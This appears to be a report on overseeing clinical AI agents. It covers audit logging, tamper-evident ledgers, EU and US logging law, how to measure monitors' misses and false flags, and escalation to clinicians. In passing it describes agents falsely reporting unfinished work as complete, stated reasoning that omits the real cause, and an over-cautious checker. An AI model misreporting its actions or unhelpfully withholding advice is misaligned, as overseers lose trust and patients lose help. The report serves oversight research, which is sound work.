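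This pair of records does not show whether Dr Okafor understood that enrolling the patient allowed the agent to raise doses without asking her. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss many consequential failures, which arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that people did not really exercise. A hospital could also record the permission the agent acted under, who granted it and, when a person reviews a case, whether they opened the evidence.

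ClinGuard's decision record includes some of the information needed to reconstruct a decision. It lists the required sign-offs, whether each person has signed, and the options the system rejected, with a reason for each. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the record shows that one nursing facility was closest to the family but had unverified capabilities, while another could give intravenous antibiotics but was outside the insurer's network. A case manager who disagrees with the choice can see which fact to check.

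### MedLog's four deployments

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four systems in working health services.

| Place | System logged | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Early warnings of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warnings of worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
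| San Diego | An LLM that extracts sepsis quality data from patient records | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predictions of missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern pilot best shows what such a log can reveal. The University Hospital of Bern was running a randomised trial of BEACON, a model that recalculates each intensive-care patient's risk every five minutes and alerts doctors when the risk crosses a threshold. MedLog recorded every prediction for the patients whose doctors received the alerts.

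Doctors had complained that BEACON raised many alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had almost the same alarm rate in that hour as patients who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors, who are usually at the bedside then. The new rule will also withhold any early alarms that are correct, and the pilot did not measure the rule's effect on patients. The hospital can check for such cases only if it keeps logging the alarms it withholds.

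The log also exposed a fault that doctors could not have seen from the bedside. BEACON relies partly on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The predicted risk fell as the last lactate result aged, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Their average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

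The likely explanation is that doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the model had learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. A patient who had gone a day without tests therefore looked safe, and a doctor could easily take the falling score as good news. BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one, but their analysis excluded the moments when blood pressure or lactate readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

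An oversight layer can make the same mistake if it treats yesterday's potassium result as today's. Its records should therefore include each input's age as well as its value. The researchers found the fault because the Bern data included the time since the last measurement for every laboratory input.

Other results from Bern are harder to interpret. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of comparable moments without one. The log shows only the order of events, so the alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. BEACON also predicted circulatory failure less accurately in women than in men, scoring 0.81 against 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot included only 64 women, and when the gap briefly crossed a warning limit in February 2026, the researchers attributed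 this to small numbers.

In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted risk passed 50%, so the records can show false alarms but not the deteriorations the model missed. For one patient, a doctor dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade, which suggests those alerts were correct.

In San Diego, the software asked the LLM each question seven times per run and took the majority answer. For about one in six patient-question pairs, the answers were not all the same. An investigator who reruns such a model may get a different answer from the one that affected the patient, so the log has to keep the original output.

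The New York pilot showed that logging can work across a whole health system. The researchers matched the pilot's records to a weather archive and found that during severe weather, patients missed more appointments and the model's predictions were less accurate. They could look for this pattern afterwards because the log had kept individual predictions with their dates.

### Making alterations detectable

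A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can quietly edit it. ClinGuard addresses this with a ledger that makes alterations detectable. The ledger relies on *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different hash. The ledger builds its protection in five steps:

1. **Freeze the inputs.** Before the agent proposes anything, the system takes a snapshot of the patient's data and calculates its hash. The sentinel judges the proposal against this snapshot, so a laboratory result that arrives two minutes later cannot change what the system appears to have known.
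2. **Bind the parts together.** The ledger entry holds the hashes of the snapshot, the proposal, the sentinel's critique and the resulting action. It also identifies the rule versions and the exact software build that produced the verdict.
3. **Chain the entries.** Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501.
4. **Sign each entry.** The component that writes the entry adds a digital signature, which shows where the entry came from.
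5. **Use an outside witness.** At intervals, the hospital sends the latest hash to a party that the operating team does not control.

The witness is necessary because an administrator with full access could delete the last 200 entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent, or could replace the whole ledger along with the software that checks it. In either case, the altered ledger would not match the hash the witness holds. This protects entries only up to the latest hash sent, so a hospital that sends one every hour could still lose up to an hour of entries without anyone being able to prove it.

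Wu and colleagues also require storage that cannot be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's own overseers. They decided against a blockchain, in which several organisations keep matching copies of a ledger, because it would add cost within a single hospital. A blockchain might still help where a hospital and an insurer do not trust each other's records.

An intact ledger can still contain false information. If a nurse labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, the ledger preserves the wrong result. It also cannot show whether a doctor read an order before signing it. If an agent has a second route into the ordering system, the ledger may miss its actions there without any gap appearing in the chain. ClinGuard reduces this risk by not letting the agent carry out actions itself.

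A hash also cannot restore the data it verifies. Wu and colleagues' example decision record describes the snapshot partly through searches, such as one for all the patient's active prescriptions. An investigator who runs that search a month later will get the prescriptions active at that time, and can use the hash to detect a mismatch but not to recover the original list. A hospital should keep a copy of the data or references to fixed versions of them.

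The ledger adds little processing time. In ClinGuard's bench tests, adding an entry took a median of 0.032 to 0.039 milliseconds, whether the ledger held 100 entries or 100,000. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. With 32 simultaneous users, adding an entry took a median of 9.1 milliseconds, compared with 26.8 seconds for the language model's work. These figures come from one workstation and stored patient data, so the ledger may be slower on a hospital network. It would have to be far slower before anyone noticed the delay.

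### How much to record and how long to keep it

Storage is more expensive. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes a day in each hospital. Agents add to the volume because one task can involve several calls to a model. In ClinGuard's load tests, each transaction needed about 3.5 calls and 16,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes).

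MedLog allows hospitals to keep full detail during pilots and after major updates, and then to collect detailed traces only from a random sample or from cases that look risky. Selecting by risk is a weak way to catch an oversight layer's missed detections, because those cases did not look risky to the layer. Noori and colleagues warn that such sampling can also hide failures that develop slowly, including a gradual increase in automation bias. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the inputs, versions and verdict for every case, including those the layer passed, and to sample only the bulky internal artifacts. Any sample should include cases chosen at random.

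Hospitals also have to decide what happens when the log fails. MedLog is designed to log in the background so that it never delays an alert or a clinical action, whereas ClinGuard authorises no action if it cannot write to its ledger. Each choice suits a different kind of output. A warning that a patient's circulation is failing should reach the doctor even if the log is down, but a routine referral can wait until the system can record it. Wu and colleagues accept that under ClinGuard's rule, an outage of the oversight layer stops the work that depends on it, so the hospital needs a manual procedure for outages.

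The right retention period depends on how long harm takes to appear. A wrong potassium value causes harm within days, but a missed cancer may surface years later. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries longer than detailed artifacts. That saves space, but a summary of the spironolactone case that kept only the verdicts would omit the row that explained the failure.

Privacy is a reason to delete records earlier. In a hypothetical breast-cancer example, Dennstädt and colleagues describe a hospital that deletes identifiable AI outputs once the legal retention period for medical records ends. It keeps performance logs for regulators, with patients' names replaced by codes. These logs can be used to measure accuracy over time, but an investigation into one patient's injury has to take place before the hospital deletes the identifiable records.

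Decisions about what to log can also distort the results. Noori and colleagues note that an organisation could reduce its recorded adverse events by narrowing its logging criteria. They recommend setting the analysis plan in advance. It would also help to require a second signature, from someone other than the owner of the oversight layer, before anyone removes a category of event from the log.

### Who may read the log

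A detailed log contains patients' data and a close record of staff behaviour, such as how many seconds a doctor spent on each order. Noori and colleagues recommend keeping full records inside the hospital, limiting access by role and giving clinicians a strong voice in how the hospital uses them. A nurse who expects managers to use the log for discipline may not comment honestly in the feedback field.

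To protect privacy, Noori and colleagues suggest storing AI outputs that influence care in the health record and keeping only pointers to them in MedLog. This would place MedLog outside the "designated record set", the US legal term for the records that patients have a right to see. Patients might then be unable to see the oversight layer's passes, unless the hospital treats a pass as an output that influenced care. The pass in the spironolactone case plainly did influence care, because it released the order. Noori and colleagues also suggest adding AI records to the health data that patients can download, which would let them see which systems took part in their care. A hospital could include proposals and verdicts in that download but withhold staff click times.

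Vendors need records of real failures to improve their products, but they may try to restrict what customers log. A large collection of inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate a model or reconstruct its hidden instructions, and could expose data used in training. If a hospital accepts such restrictions, the vendor may have the only full record when its product fails.

Hospitals can avoid some of this dependence by placing the logging software at the gateway between their own systems and the vendor's model. There, the software can record the model's inputs and outputs without any change to the product. It cannot record steps inside the vendor's system, so the contract has to cover those.

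### Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and MedLog can store this text among the internal artifacts. Investigators can use the text to establish what the model wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the output, because a model can produce a plausible account that omits the real cause.

In the spironolactone case, the agent's working note reads "potassium normal". The note helps locate the error, since the value was already wrong when the agent wrote it down, but it does not explain how 5.8 became 3.8. Stated reasoning can also mislead reviewers, as it misled the LLM judges in Ghafouri's experiment when they looked for wrong clinical values.

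A better test is to replay the decision. The investigator gives the same version of the agent the same snapshot, then changes one input at a time. If the agent misreads potassium only when the result arrives in a particular laboratory format, the format is a likely cause. Because a language model's answers vary, each version of the test needs several runs. The test also requires the old model, which a company that hosts its own model may withdraw. A contract can require the vendor to keep retired versions for a set period.

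ClinGuard's fixed rules are easier to replay because their verdicts should not vary between runs. Statistical comparison also works without any explanation from the model. The Bern researchers found BEACON's fault by comparing its inputs and outputs across thousands of records.

The same caution applies to an agent's reports of its own actions, since it may write that it has sent a referral when it has completed only some of the steps. Wu and colleagues treat such a report as an explanation and look for separate evidence that the action took place, such as an acknowledgement from the nursing facility. In their tests, ClinGuard caught all 300 proposals in which they removed steps from a task and marked it complete. They designed these faults around the framework's own checks, so the result shows that the check works but not how often it would catch false reports that arise naturally.

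### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act sets out its logging duties in three articles. Article 12 concerns design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The law firm copy of the article, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes that the logs must serve:

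- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- supporting the provider's monitoring after the product goes on sale;
- allowing the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

For AI in medical devices, the article applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Shojaei and colleagues give the minimum period as six months. In the prostate-scan example they analyse, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the product and not individual cases. Six months may be too short for the logs in that example, because a cancer that the AI wrongly ruled out could take longer to come to light. A hospital can keep its logs for longer if data-protection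 law permits it.

The duty to keep logs depends on who controls them, so the evidence can be split between organizations. If the hospital runs the clinical agent and a vendor hosts the oversight layer, each may hold one of the two linked records. The hospital then needs a contractual right to the vendor's record, and both systems must use the same run identifier.

Article 12 states what logs are for but leaves most of the clinical detail open. For prostate scans, Shojaei and colleagues recommend recording the AI's decision and confidence, the model version, the scanner settings, the time, any override and the clinician's notes. If someone later sends a ruled-out scan to a radiologist, the log should show the original result, the decision to escalate and the reason. To limit the extra work, they suggest adding a few structured fields to the software radiologists already use. *EU AI Act Article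 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. That is the paper's reading of the law, but a hospital that also records delegation and review would be better prepared if regulators adopt it.

In the United States, the main federal logging rule comes from HIPAA, the health privacy law. Its audit-control standard, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing or using electronic patient information. According to the US health department, HHS (2017), the rule binds "covered entities", such as hospitals and insurers, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A vendor that processes patient data for a hospital would normally be a business associate. HHS also describes audit trails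 as records of activity by software processes as well as by users, so they cover an agent's activity.

The HIPAA standard protects the privacy and security of data but does not specify what a record of an AI decision must contain. A hospital could plausibly comply with a log showing that the agent's account read a chart and placed an order, even if it kept no record of the oversight layer's verdict or the potassium value behind it. To reconstruct the decision, a US hospital has to require that these details be recorded, both in its own policies and in its vendor contracts.

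## Measuring missed errors and false flags

A hospital can count the oversight layer's mistakes from a complete log, but only after someone has judged which outputs were unsafe. Staff do this for flagged outputs as part of their work. It is much harder to do for outputs the layer passed.

### One month of 10,000 outputs

A clinical agent produces 10,000 outputs in a month, of which 2% are unsafe. The oversight layer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

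| | Unsafe | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 27%. Staff will handle about 22 flags a day, nearly three in four of them needless, even though the layer passes 95% of sound outputs. There are 49 sound outputs for every unsafe one, so wrongly flagging just 5% of the sound ones produces most of the flags.

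The same layer would have a higher positive predictive value if the agent it checked were worse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. If 24.6% of the agent's outputs were unsafe, 85% of the layer's flags would be correct, but the layer would miss 246 unsafe outputs a month instead of 20. A hospital that sees the layer's positive predictive value rise should therefore check whether the agent has got worse.

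### Auditing the outputs that passed

The 20 misses make up about one in 467 passed outputs. The simplest way to look for them is to have clinicians review a random sample of those outputs. Suppose they review 300 a month, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Each sampled output has a 1 − 20/9,330, or 0.99786, chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound, and that the audit finds no misses that month, is 0.99786 to the power of 300, or about 53%.

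If reviewers find no misses in *n* randomly selected passed outputs, the true miss rate among passed outputs is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 reviews the limit is 1%, which allows about 93 misses among the 9,330 passed outputs. With 93 misses and 180 correct flags, the layer's sensitivity would be 66%, so a clean audit of this size isn't enough to distinguish a layer with 90% sensitivity from a much worse one.

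The same arithmetic applies to published safety results. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians watched 100 patients chat with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, before clinic visits and never had to stop a chat. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whom clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care, so it provides little evidence about those groups.

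For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 misses, the hospital needs about 1,400 random reviews, or some 117 hours of work. (This treats each review as an independent draw. The exact figure is slightly lower because reviewers never see the same output twice.)

Reviewers can save time by looking where misses are likely. If 15 of the 20 misses lie in the riskiest 1,000 passed outputs, the miss rate there is 1.5%, and about 200 reviews give the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The hospital has to define "riskiest" without using the layer's own risk score, because the layer has already passed these outputs. It could use facts such as the type of drug, the patient's kidney function and the age of the latest laboratory result.

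Targeted sampling helps reviewers find misses but doesn't reliably estimate the total. Suppose reviewers find three misses in 200 risky outputs and none in 100 of the other 8,330. Multiplying each group's miss rate by its size gives an estimate of 15 misses in the risky group and none in the rest. But finding no misses in a sample of 100 is consistent with as many as about 250 misses in the larger group. The hospital needs targeted reviews to find failures it can learn from, and random reviews, combined over many months, to estimate the total.

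Even a full year of audits gives only a rough estimate. At 300 random reviews a month, they would find about eight misses in total. Allowing for chance, that count is compatible with 9 to 41 actual misses a month, and so with a sensitivity of about 81% to 95%. The calculation also assumes that neither the agent nor the layer changed during the year, which is unlikely for software that vendors update often. A clinic with 500 outputs a month would have only about one miss a month to find, so it would have to pool its audits with other sites running the same versions.

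### What ADVOCATE's targets would accept

ARPA-H's call for bids requires the supervisory agent's "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" to exceed 85% in the first stage and 95% in the second. The same targets apply to recognising good treatment recommendations, measuring how often the clinical agent makes things up, and judging how uncertain its reasoning is. For judging urgency and the risk of an intervention, the targets are over 90% in the first stage and 97% in the second.

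The call does not define what these percentages measure, and it sets no separate limits for missed detections and false flags. If the evaluator measured the share of all verdicts that were correct, a layer that flagged nothing would score 98% in the example, because 98% of the outputs are sound. The working layer in the example catches 180 unsafe outputs, but only 94.9% of its verdicts are correct, so it would narrowly miss the 95% target that a layer flagging nothing would meet.

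ADVOCATE's targets for the clinical agent add to the problem, because they require a serious error rate below 5% in the first stage and below 3% in the second. If the supervisor's accuracy targets counted the same outputs, a supervisor that approved every output would score over 95% in the first stage and over 97% in the second, and would meet its own target both times.

Real data show the same distortion. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung et al., 2026) compared simple alarm rules on 467 readings that patients had taken at home with blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. Clinicians had judged that 104 of the readings needed action within a day. A rule with fixed limits caught 102 of them and raised 148 false alarms. A rule that compared each reading with the patient's own recent history caught only 19 and raised 22 false alarms, because it treated chronically abnormal values as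 normal. The second rule had higher overall accuracy, 77% compared with 68%, although it missed 85 of the readings that needed action.

Separate limits avoid this. The next table applies four combinations to the same 10,000 outputs.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 30 | 1,470 | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 20 | 490 | 27% |
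| 95% | 95% | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| 95% | 99% | 10 | 98 | 66% |

Even if ARPA-H required 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 72% of the flags clinicians see would still be wrong. Raising specificity to 99% would help clinicians far more than any further gain in sensitivity. For patients, the minimum sensitivity matters most, and a hospital could reasonably set a higher minimum for errors that can kill.

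ARPA-H amended the call twice before bidding closed in April 2026. The official notice, reproduced on SamSearch's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), does not list the section containing the targets among those that changed. The second amendment narrowed the clinical agent's scope to heart failure and, according to Apadula's summary for bidders, *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging bids. When agents do more without a clinician, people have fewer chances to catch what the supervisor misses.

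The gap is still easy to close. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as its independent evaluator and, according to the call, expects it to help develop the measures. The laboratory could report sensitivity and specificity separately, on test sets that contain enough unsafe outputs. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 95%, it would need at least 59 unsafe outputs, and with only 59 the supervisor would have to catch every one.

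### Tests with planted errors

Because natural errors are rare, developers insert errors deliberately. Wu and colleagues took one proposal for each of 200 synthetic patients and 100 patients from stored hospital records, and made five faulty copies of each proposal. They counted a fault as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty copy and did not fire on the original.

| Planted fault | Caught, synthetic patients | Caught, stored records |
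|---|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| The proposal cites an invented policy | 99.0% | 100% |
| A step comes before its precondition | 100% | 100% |
| The patient data are out of date | 100% | 100% |
| Partial work appears as complete | 100% | 100% |
| **All faults** | **91.1%** | **87.4%** |

The figures for missing prerequisites are low partly because none of the original proposals had the required preadmission screening form. The check often fired on the original as well, and those pairs did not count. The fault still changed the verdict from a request for revision to a hard block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the stored ones. Because the forms were missing, the test also can't show how often this check would raise a false flag in a hospital where they exist.

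Of the other four checks, three never fired on the original proposals in 200 synthetic cases. The fourth fired twice, both times on a malformed policy identifier that the agent itself had produced. Wu and colleagues scored both as false alarms, although the flags were correct and the test had wrongly assumed the proposals were sound.

Because all five faults come from ClinGuard's own rules, the results don't show how well it would catch natural errors. Wu and colleagues plan to collect natural errors from incident reports and from the shadow phase of the Duke trial. Their separate load test didn't measure specificity either. ClinGuard escalated or vetoed all 674 proposals, though only 5% contained a violation serious enough for a hard block on safety or financial grounds. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks but was not tested on any harmless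 messages, so a layer that blocks everything would have scored the same.

Planted errors can also overstate a layer's sensitivity if they are easier to catch than the agent's real errors. Suppose that, of the 200 unsafe outputs in the example, 160 are slips that the layer recognises easily, and it catches 156 of them. The other 40 come from misunderstandings that the layer shares with the agent, and it catches 24. Overall sensitivity is 90%, but a test built only from the easy slips would give 97.5%. If the vendor then improves the agent and halves the number of easy slips, sensitivity falls to 85% even though the layer hasn't changed, because the shared errors now make up a larger proportion of the unsafe outputs.

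### AI checkers and the errors they share

Checkers built on language models can judge content that no fixed rule covers, but their developers often evaluate them with the same or other language models. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks answers to patients' medical questions. A small model classifies the question and sets limits on the reply, and a larger one, GPT-4o-mini, drafts it. Two copies of a small Llama model then score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for hallucination (invented or unsupported claims). The system releases the reply if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it asks for up to three rewrites and blocks the reply if none passes.

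The most informative test gave the hallucination checker 200 questions, each paired with a true and a hallucinated answer. The checker had an AUROC of 77.0%, which means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 78.5% at the most favourable threshold. A checker that flagged every answer would score 67%, because half the answers were hallucinated. The checker caught crude inventions but was weaker on plausible ones, which patients are least likely to notice.

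The headline results are much higher, with 98.7% to 99.8% of replies on three test sets counted as "deployable", compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But a reply counted as deployable when the same two checkers gave it low scores, and no clinician reviewed the replies, so these figures mostly show that the system releases replies that its own checkers approve. The paper also reports no replies that were safe but hallucinated, which is hard to believe from a checker that ranks nearly a quarter of pairs wrongly.

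CareGuardAI's false flags are also unmeasured, though Nasarian and colleagues list excessive caution as a limitation. In one of their examples, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The checkers reasonably reject a draft with fixed doses, since the right dose depends on weight. The final reply says that over-the-counter medicine may help and refers the parent to a professional, but doesn't ask the child's weight. This reply would pass a test that counts only unsafe replies.

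The required response time also limits accuracy. CareGuardAI took an average of 13.8 seconds per question, whereas ADVOCATE requires its supervisor to respond in under one second by the end of the second stage. An evaluator should test the layer at the speed it will run in the clinic, because even a thorough check can't prevent a miss if it finishes after the reply has gone out.

#### Errors of omission

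In *First, do NOHARM*, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. An oversight layer that checks only the statements in an output will miss these omissions. If it caught 90% of harmful statements, it would catch fewer than 18 of every 100 severe errors, but its reported sensitivity could still be 90% if it were measured only on the statements it checked.

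A second language model used as a checker may fail to notice missing advice because it would have left out the same advice itself. *IatroBench* (2026) measured harm from omission in six models and found it in all of them, with average scores from 0.79 to 2.28, where higher is worse. Harm from wrong or dangerous statements averaged less than 0.5 in four of the six.

The main judge in *IatroBench* was Anthropic's Opus, which also received the best omission score of the six models. That score may be accurate, but a model's rating of its own answers is weak evidence. The benchmark also includes scores from Google's Gemini Flash for comparison, and any hospital that uses an AI judge should add a second one from a different developer.

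Some evidence suggests that extra models help. In *First, do NOHARM*, teams of AI agents did better than general-purpose models working alone, so the models' errors can't all have been the same. The NOHARM benchmark needed 12,747 expert annotations, which few hospitals could repeat, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models to judge medical harm. A jury could screen far more outputs than physicians can, but physicians would still need to check a random sample of its unanimous verdicts because several models can make the same mistake.

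To catch omissions, a hospital should audit a sample of patients as well as a sample of outputs. If an agent overlooks a patient's rapid weight gain and proposes nothing, there is no output to review. For each sampled patient, reviewers should ask what the agent ought to have done.

#### When the alarm fails on the worst cases

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for consumers, is supposed to show a banner reading "Help is available", with a link to crisis lines, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts (heise online, *ChatGPT Health*). Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. heise online reports that the banner appeared reliably after vague, passive statements. It was less likely to appear when the user had a specific plan for self-harm, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health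 questions triage efficacy*.

A specific plan usually means greater danger, so the safeguard was least reliable where a miss would do the most harm. A single sensitivity figure for all the suicide cases would have hidden this. A hospital can look for this pattern by testing matched cases that differ only in severity, and by reporting sensitivity separately for the highest-risk group.

AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that a chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. Moving the threshold for urgency would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so reducing both requires better information or a better model.

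### When clinicians disagree about the right answer

Every figure so far assumes that someone knows which outputs were unsafe, but clinicians' judgments can be inconsistent. In a study by Kim and colleagues, three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 home readings as an emergency, urgent, worth monitoring or not an issue. Three of the six graded each reading independently, and all three agreed on only 42.8% of the readings. When clinicians saw the same reading again, they matched their own earlier grade 75.8% of the time on average, and one physician did so only 55% of the time.

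Kim and colleagues scored the same set of answers from an AI agent against two reference standards and got different results. Against the majority vote of three clinicians, the agent's sensitivity for readings that needed action within a day was 88.5%, its specificity 85.7% and its positive predictive value 63.9%. These figures exclude 33 readings on which all three clinicians disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. When the researchers used all 500 readings and took the most serious grade any clinician gave, sensitivity fell to 80.0% and specificity rose to 92.0%.

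The agent graded patients' readings, not another AI's outputs, so its accuracy does not transfer to an oversight layer. Its positive predictive value would transfer least, because that value depends on how common problems are, and more than a fifth of the readings needed action. If only 2% of outputs were unsafe, about 11% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Reviewing disagreements can bias the result further. The agent gave a more serious grade than the panel majority in 105 cases and a less serious one in 38. Two physicians reviewed the 17 largest overestimates and eventually decided that none was a clear error. They could see the agent's reasoning, which may have shown them something the panel had overlooked or simply persuaded them. Nobody reviewed the 38 underestimates this way, so the review could clear the agent of false alarms but could not uncover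 further misses. The researchers, who work for the company that runs the agent, also had two language models, one of which was the model behind the agent, sort the overestimates into patterns.

Reviewer error distorts an audit of passed outputs even more, because real misses are so rare. Suppose the reviewers wrongly mark 1% of sound outputs as unsafe. In a sample of 300, they will wrongly report about three misses, while the sample will contain on average fewer than one real miss. A hospital that scaled up the reported number would conclude that the layer was missing roughly 100 unsafe outputs a month, about five times the true figure.

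A second clinician should judge every suspected miss before the hospital counts it as one. Neither reviewer should know whether the layer flagged the output or what the other reviewer decided. The hospital can hide the layer's decisions by mixing flagged and passed outputs in the same batch, and a third clinician can settle disagreements. The hospital should then report sensitivity under both the majority view and the strictest view. If the two results are far apart, it may need to define "unsafe" more clearly before trying to improve the layer.

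### Changing a threshold without creating misses

With 490 false flags a month, staff will ask for fewer. Suppose one rule in the example flags any dose increase when the latest potassium result is more than 24 hours old. It produces 312 of the 670 flags, and only 12 of those 312 are correct. The hospital could switch the rule off, or apply it only to patients whose drugs or kidney disease can raise potassium.

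| | Current rule | Rule off | Rule narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 670 | 358 | 428 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 168 | 178 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 47% | 42% |
| Misses | 20 | 32 | 22 |

Switching the rule off raises misses by 60%, and the monthly audit of 300 passed outputs would still find no misses about 37% of the time. It looks like the best choice on every measure that staff can see, because flags fall by almost half and a much larger share of them are correct. Narrowing the rule removes most of the same burden and adds two misses. To find that option, the hospital has to examine the flags it plans to suppress, which it can do in five steps.

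**1. Record why staff dismiss flags.** A dismissed flag is not always a false one. A short list of reason codes is enough to separate the main cases:

- The layer used wrong or missing data.
- The rule does not suit this patient.
- The flag was right, but someone had already dealt with the problem.
- The flag was right, but nothing could be done.
- The reviewer could not tell.

Only the first two suggest a false flag. If the hospital counted every dismissal as a false flag, it might loosen a rule that was working. A flag can also be correct even when the patient comes to no harm, because it may have prompted a doctor to recheck the potassium.

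Clinicians can review a sample of transactions without seeing the oversight layer's verdicts. Wu and colleagues propose using clinicians who did not write the rule, and drawing extra cases from close to the threshold, where a small change matters most. They suggest a few hundred transactions for each workflow and unit, but say that nobody has validated this number. If the reviewers disagree, the record should note it as a sign that the rule itself is unclear.

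The hospital runs the old and new rules on the same stored outputs and lists every case whose verdict changes. Under ClinGuard's design, staff must review each newly blocked case, and a named person must approve each newly allowed one. The list also narrows the search for misses. If the hospital removes the potassium rule, the 12 new misses will be among 312 newly passed outputs, which a clinician could read in about 26 hours, instead of among 9,642.

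Each rule must also pass a fixed set of tests before it can block anything. The tests include cases that must trigger the rule, cases that must not, and cases with too little information to decide either way. The 12 correct potassium flags belong in the first group, so that a test will fail if anyone later removes the protection.

**4. Shadow mode.** The old rule stays in force while the software records what the new one would have done. This tests the new rule on this month's patients and on recent changes, such as a laboratory format that changed last week, which stored cases don't cover. At 10,000 outputs a month, a few weeks should reveal a large change in the number of flags, but a small rise in misses will take longer to detect.

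**5. Releasing the rule and monitoring what it suppresses.** Wu and colleagues want the hospital to record the new value, the permitted range, the sample reviewers judged, the reason for the choice and the person who approved it. The software should also keep logging the flags it no longer sends, as the Bern hospital must do for its first-hour alarms, so that clinicians can review a random sample each month.

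The approval holds only until the workflow, the rules or the supervised model changes, at which point Wu and colleagues require a new calibration. An update could make the agent rely on old potassium results more often. The flags that the hospital suppressed because only 12 in 312 were correct might then include many more real errors.

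## Escalating a case to a person

A correct flag protects a patient only if someone with the authority to act sees it in time. In the Friday evening example, a correct referral sat unopened until Monday. To prevent this, a hospital has to specify each step between the flag and the end of the case, and decide how it will detect a failed step.

### The steps from trigger to closure

1. **Trigger.** A set condition starts the escalation, such as a broken rule or a patient's request. If the condition is too narrow, unsafe cases turn up in audits of passed outputs. If it is too broad, staff dismiss most of what they receive.
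2. **Pending action.** While the case waits, the software can hold the action, let it go ahead or keep a safe existing treatment running. ClinGuard leaves high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Holding suits a dose increase that can wait an hour, but not an antibiotic for sepsis. A patient waiting for a held reply also needs to know that a person is reviewing the conversation and what to do if symptoms worsen. Failures at this step appear as overdue treatments, or as actions that took effect before anyone reviewed them.
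3. **Reviewer.** The treating clinician knows the patient, a duty nurse or pharmacist is easier to reach, and a specialist knows the problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. If the reviewer lacks either, the log will show cases passing from one person to another without a decision.
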